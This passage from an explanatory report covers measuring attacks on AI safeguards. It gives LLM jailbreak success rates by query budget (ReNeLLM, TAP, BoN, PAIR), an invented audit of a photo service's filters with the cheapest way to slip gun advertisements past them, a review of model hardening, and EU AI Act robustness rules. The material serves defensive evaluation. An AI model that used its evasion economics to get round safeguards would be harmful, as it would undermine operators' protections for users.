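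| Attack | 1 call | 5 calls | 10 calls | 30 calls | 100 calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReNeLLM | 40.4 | 83.8 | 92.4 | 97.8 | 99.4 |
| TAP | 16.4 | 36.4 | 45.2 | 59.6 | 71.6 |
| BoN | 9.2 | 27.2 | 38.4 | 59.6 | 78.6 |
| PAIR | 0.8 | 29.8 | 36.8 | 43.0 | 54.4 |

PAIR is slightly ahead of BoN at five calls but 24 points behind at 100. A supplier could also make a safeguard look better than it is by cutting the test from 100 calls to five, which would halve TAP's measured success rate from 72 to 36 percent.

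The exact rates matter less than how they change with the budget. The set had only 100 requests, and He and colleagues warn against reading much into small differences. The five targets, which included GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, are well behind current models. The study didn't cover attacks that unfold over a conversation, and counting calls doesn't account for their length or price.

Attackers may call a model of their own as well as the target. On one Llama model, ReNeLLM reached a 60 percent success rate with a budget of one call to the target, but made an average of 17 calls to the attacker's own model. PAIR needed a budget of 13 calls to the target and made about seven to the attacker's model. The target's operator can limit only the calls it receives, so such a limit would slow PAIR more than ReNeLLM.

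An evaluation needs to count blocked calls separately from successful attacks, because a provider may close accounts that trigger too many blocks. He et al. ran two versions of an attack on Claude Sonnet 4.6, using 100 requests. The provider's filter blocked 40 percent of the first version's calls (about 640) and 15 percent of the second's (about 180). If the provider closed an account after every ten blocked calls, the attacker would need about 64 accounts for the first version and 18 for the second. The second version also succeeded on more requests, 57 percent compared with 46 percent.

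An operator should therefore plot an attack's success against the number of queries, accounts and flagged queries it uses. Suppose one attack on the photo service takes 300 uploads, 200 of them blocked, and another takes 5,000 uploads, 20 of them blocked. Judged by queries alone, the shorter attack looks far more dangerous. But if the service closes accounts after ten blocked uploads, the shorter attack uses up 20 accounts and the longer one only two. At 96 uploads per account per day, the longer attack would take two accounts about 26 days, so an impatient attacker might still prefer to buy 20 accounts for the shorter one.

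### An invented audit of the photo service

The figures in this audit are invented. The photo service has four safeguards around its model:

- a caption search that holds pictures whose captions contain a price
- a second image check that works from the full-size picture
- a limit that closes an account after ten blocked uploads
- a detector that rejects near-copies of earlier uploads

The testers know how all four work. They try to publish 200 gun advertisements, using up to 1,000 uploads and ten accounts for each. The operator also runs a typical day's million honest uploads through each version and counts how many the safeguards stop, excluding any that the model itself blocks.

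| Safeguards running | Advertisements published, out of 200 | Honest uploads stopped per day |
|---|---|---|
| None | 184 | 0 |
| All four | 22 | 2,900 |
| All except the second image check | 64 | 2,300 |
| All except the caption search | 22 | 1,400 |
| All except the blocked-upload limit | 25 | 2,800 |
| All except the near-copy detector | 22 | 2,200 |
| Only the caption search and second image check | 118 | 2,100 |

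The second image check is worth keeping, because almost three times as many advertisements get through without it. The caption search made no difference, because the testers knew about it and left prices out of their captions.

Real sellers may be more careless, so the operator also checks 500 advertisements that staff removed last month. The caption search would have caught 40 that everything else missed. But it also holds about 45,000 honest uploads a month, or more than 1,100 for each advertisement it catches, so the operator removes the caption search.

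The near-copy detector adds nothing while the blocked-upload limit is running. The limit adds little while the detector is running, and the difference between 22 and 25 could easily be chance. But when the testers switch off both, 118 advertisements get through. An operator who removed safeguards only one at a time might conclude that neither mattered and delete both. Testers should therefore also remove pairs of safeguards that protect against the same kind of attack.

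The operator keeps the limit because it stops far fewer honest uploads. The detector stays in place but only records near-copies, so staff can make it block them again if somebody finds a bug in the counter. The testers then attack this arrangement, which the table doesn't include, and publish 23 advertisements. The service now stops 700 honest uploads a day, down from 2,900.

A result of 23 in 200 is compatible with a true success rate of roughly 8 to 17 percent. Whether that is low enough depends partly on what each success costs the attacker. If the testers used an average of six accounts per advertisement, at $2 per account, the accounts for all 200 advertisements would cost $2,400, or about $104 for each of the 23 published.

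Seven of the 23 advertisements got through on their first upload, after the testers had prepared them offline. A seller could therefore pay much less by uploading each of the 200 once and abandoning any that the service blocked. Each account lasts until its tenth blocked upload, so this would take about 20 accounts and cost $40, or about $6 per published advertisement, not counting the time spent preparing the pictures. Operators should calculate the work factor for the attacker's cheapest strategy, which may not be the one the testers used.

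A stricter upload limit would hardly affect this seller, so the operator would have to improve the checks on the picture or make the model itself harder to fool.

### Whether the model needs hardening

Developers can harden a model, usually by training it on adversarial examples. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, by Raff, Benaroch and Farris, argues that most companies have no immediate need to do this. The latest version, from 2025, points out that hardening can take 100 to more than 1,000 times as much computing as ordinary training and usually makes the model less accurate on non-adversarial inputs.

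They compare the costs with a simple calculation. Suppose an ordinary model has accuracy *A*, a share *p* of its inputs are attacks, and every attack works. A hardened model has accuracy *A* − *z* on everything, including attacks. If all mistakes cost the same, the two break even when

(1 − *p*)(1 − *A*) + *p* = 1 − *A* + *z*,

which simplifies to *z* = *pA*. With 95 percent accuracy and attacks making up 1 percent of inputs, the hardened model has to be at least 94.05 percent accurate to be worthwhile, even if the extra training is free.

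Raff and colleagues acknowledge that a successful attack may cost far more than an ordinary mistake. If it costs *r* times as much, their starting equation gives

*z* = *rpA* / (1 − *p* + *rp*).

Suppose 50 of the photo service's million daily uploads are attacks. If each published gun advertisement did as much harm as one ordinary mistake, hardening would be worthwhile only if it reduced accuracy by less than 0.005 percentage points. If each advertisement did as much harm as 1,000 ordinary mistakes, the operator could accept a loss of about 4.5 points. The decision depends heavily on how common attacks are and how much harm a successful one does, and few operators know either number.

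The paper recommends measuring *p* by carefully checking a random sample of the model's answers, which takes a lot of work when attacks are rare. If staff check 3,000 uploads and find no attacks, they can be 95 percent confident that attacks make up less than 0.1 percent of uploads, which could still mean almost 1,000 a day. To show that there are fewer than 50 a day, they would have to check about 60,000 uploads without finding an attack, which would take 2,000 hours at two minutes each.

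Raff and colleagues also suggest measures that make attacks harder without changing how well the model resists them. A company could require a payment card at sign-up, add hand-written rules, look for customers whose behaviour doesn't fit their stated purpose, or retrain its model every few months so that prepared attacks stop working.

Raff and colleagues apply this reasoning to eight cases, most of them from MITRE ATLAS, a public collection of attacks on AI systems. In one, criminals used stolen photographs and faked video to get past a Chinese tax office's facial recognition and fraudulently obtained $77 million. The researchers suggest that the office could have registered people in person and given them cryptographic keys to sign their invoices. This seems sensible, because a fake video can't produce the victim's signature. But people can lose keys or have them stolen, and nobody tested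 how much fraud the change would have prevented.

Transfer attacks weaken the paper's argument that attacks requiring full knowledge of the model are generally impractical. That argument rests partly on the idea that someone with that much access would have easier ways to do harm. But Gmail used a file-type model that Google had published, so the researchers who attacked it didn't have to break into anything. Raff and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem in the Cylance case, where anyone could study the product at home, and call hardening one of the few workable defences there.

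The paper also cites research in which attacks succeeded at most 33 percent of the time when the attacker had imperfect knowledge, compared with 100 percent with full knowledge. A 33 percent success rate may be enough for an attacker who can try again, since three independent attempts would give about a 70 percent chance of at least one success. The road tests of commercial cars support the paper's position better, because only 6.7 percent of the trials with the stickers succeeded.

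Raff and colleagues themselves recommend considering hardened models for high-stakes uses, and they name governments, banks, and companies whose models many other businesses build into their own products. The case for hardening is less clear for cars. Hitting a pedestrian is equally terrible whether the model made an ordinary mistake or was attacked, so *r* in their formula is close to 1. If attacks are rare, a hardened model that misses more pedestrians in normal driving could cause more deaths than it prevents. This would change if one attack worked on thousands of cars at once.

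Adaptive attackers also threaten measures outside the model. Researchers have defeated detectors of near-copies by learning from their rejections, and have fooled both a camera and a lidar with a single dented traffic cone. Raff and colleagues did not test the measures they recommend, and they say the attack likelihoods in their comparison come partly from their own judgement. Tests of Google's file-type model give some evidence for retraining, but a determined attacker could undo most of the benefit.

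The paper makes a good case for trying cheaper measures before hardening, but it doesn't show that those measures will be enough for any particular service. It advises companies to plan for hardening in the long term, because attackers will turn to the model once other weaknesses are gone. An operator can find out whether its service needs hardening by treating a hardened model as another safeguard in step 4. The photo service's testers could swap one in and count how many of the seven first-upload successes it prevents and how many more pictures from honest users it blocks.

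### What EU law requires

The European Commission's *Article 15* page sets out the EU AI Act's rules on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity for high-risk systems. These systems must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults. Suppliers can choose to achieve this through redundancy, including backup or fail-safe plans, but they don't have to. The systems must also resist attempts by outsiders to exploit their vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, suppliers must include measures to prevent, detect and respond to adversarial examples.

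Article 15 doesn't set a query limit, a maximum attack success rate or a testing method. It requires suppliers to state their system's accuracy in its instructions, but not how often attacks succeed. A supplier could meet this requirement by reporting 95 percent accuracy on ordinary inputs, but a buyer couldn't use that figure to judge how well the system resists an adaptive attacker.

These rules don't apply yet because an amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, extended the deadlines when it took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and biometrics, and 2 August 2028 for high-risk systems built into regulated products. The photo service probably falls outside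 these groups, but the rules could cover a program that screens job applicants.

Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026) notes that the delay gives the EU's standards committee time to publish standards explaining how suppliers can comply. Those standards will have a lot to clarify, because Nolte et al.'s *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* identifies shortcomings in Article 15 and a gap between its legal terms and those of machine-learning research.

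A rule that permits redundancy doesn't show that a particular redundant check works. The photo service could have described all four of its safeguards as redundancy, even though the caption search stopped none of the testers' advertisements. Besides success rates at several budgets, a buyer should ask the supplier for results with each safeguard switched off and ask whether the testers knew how the safeguards worked.
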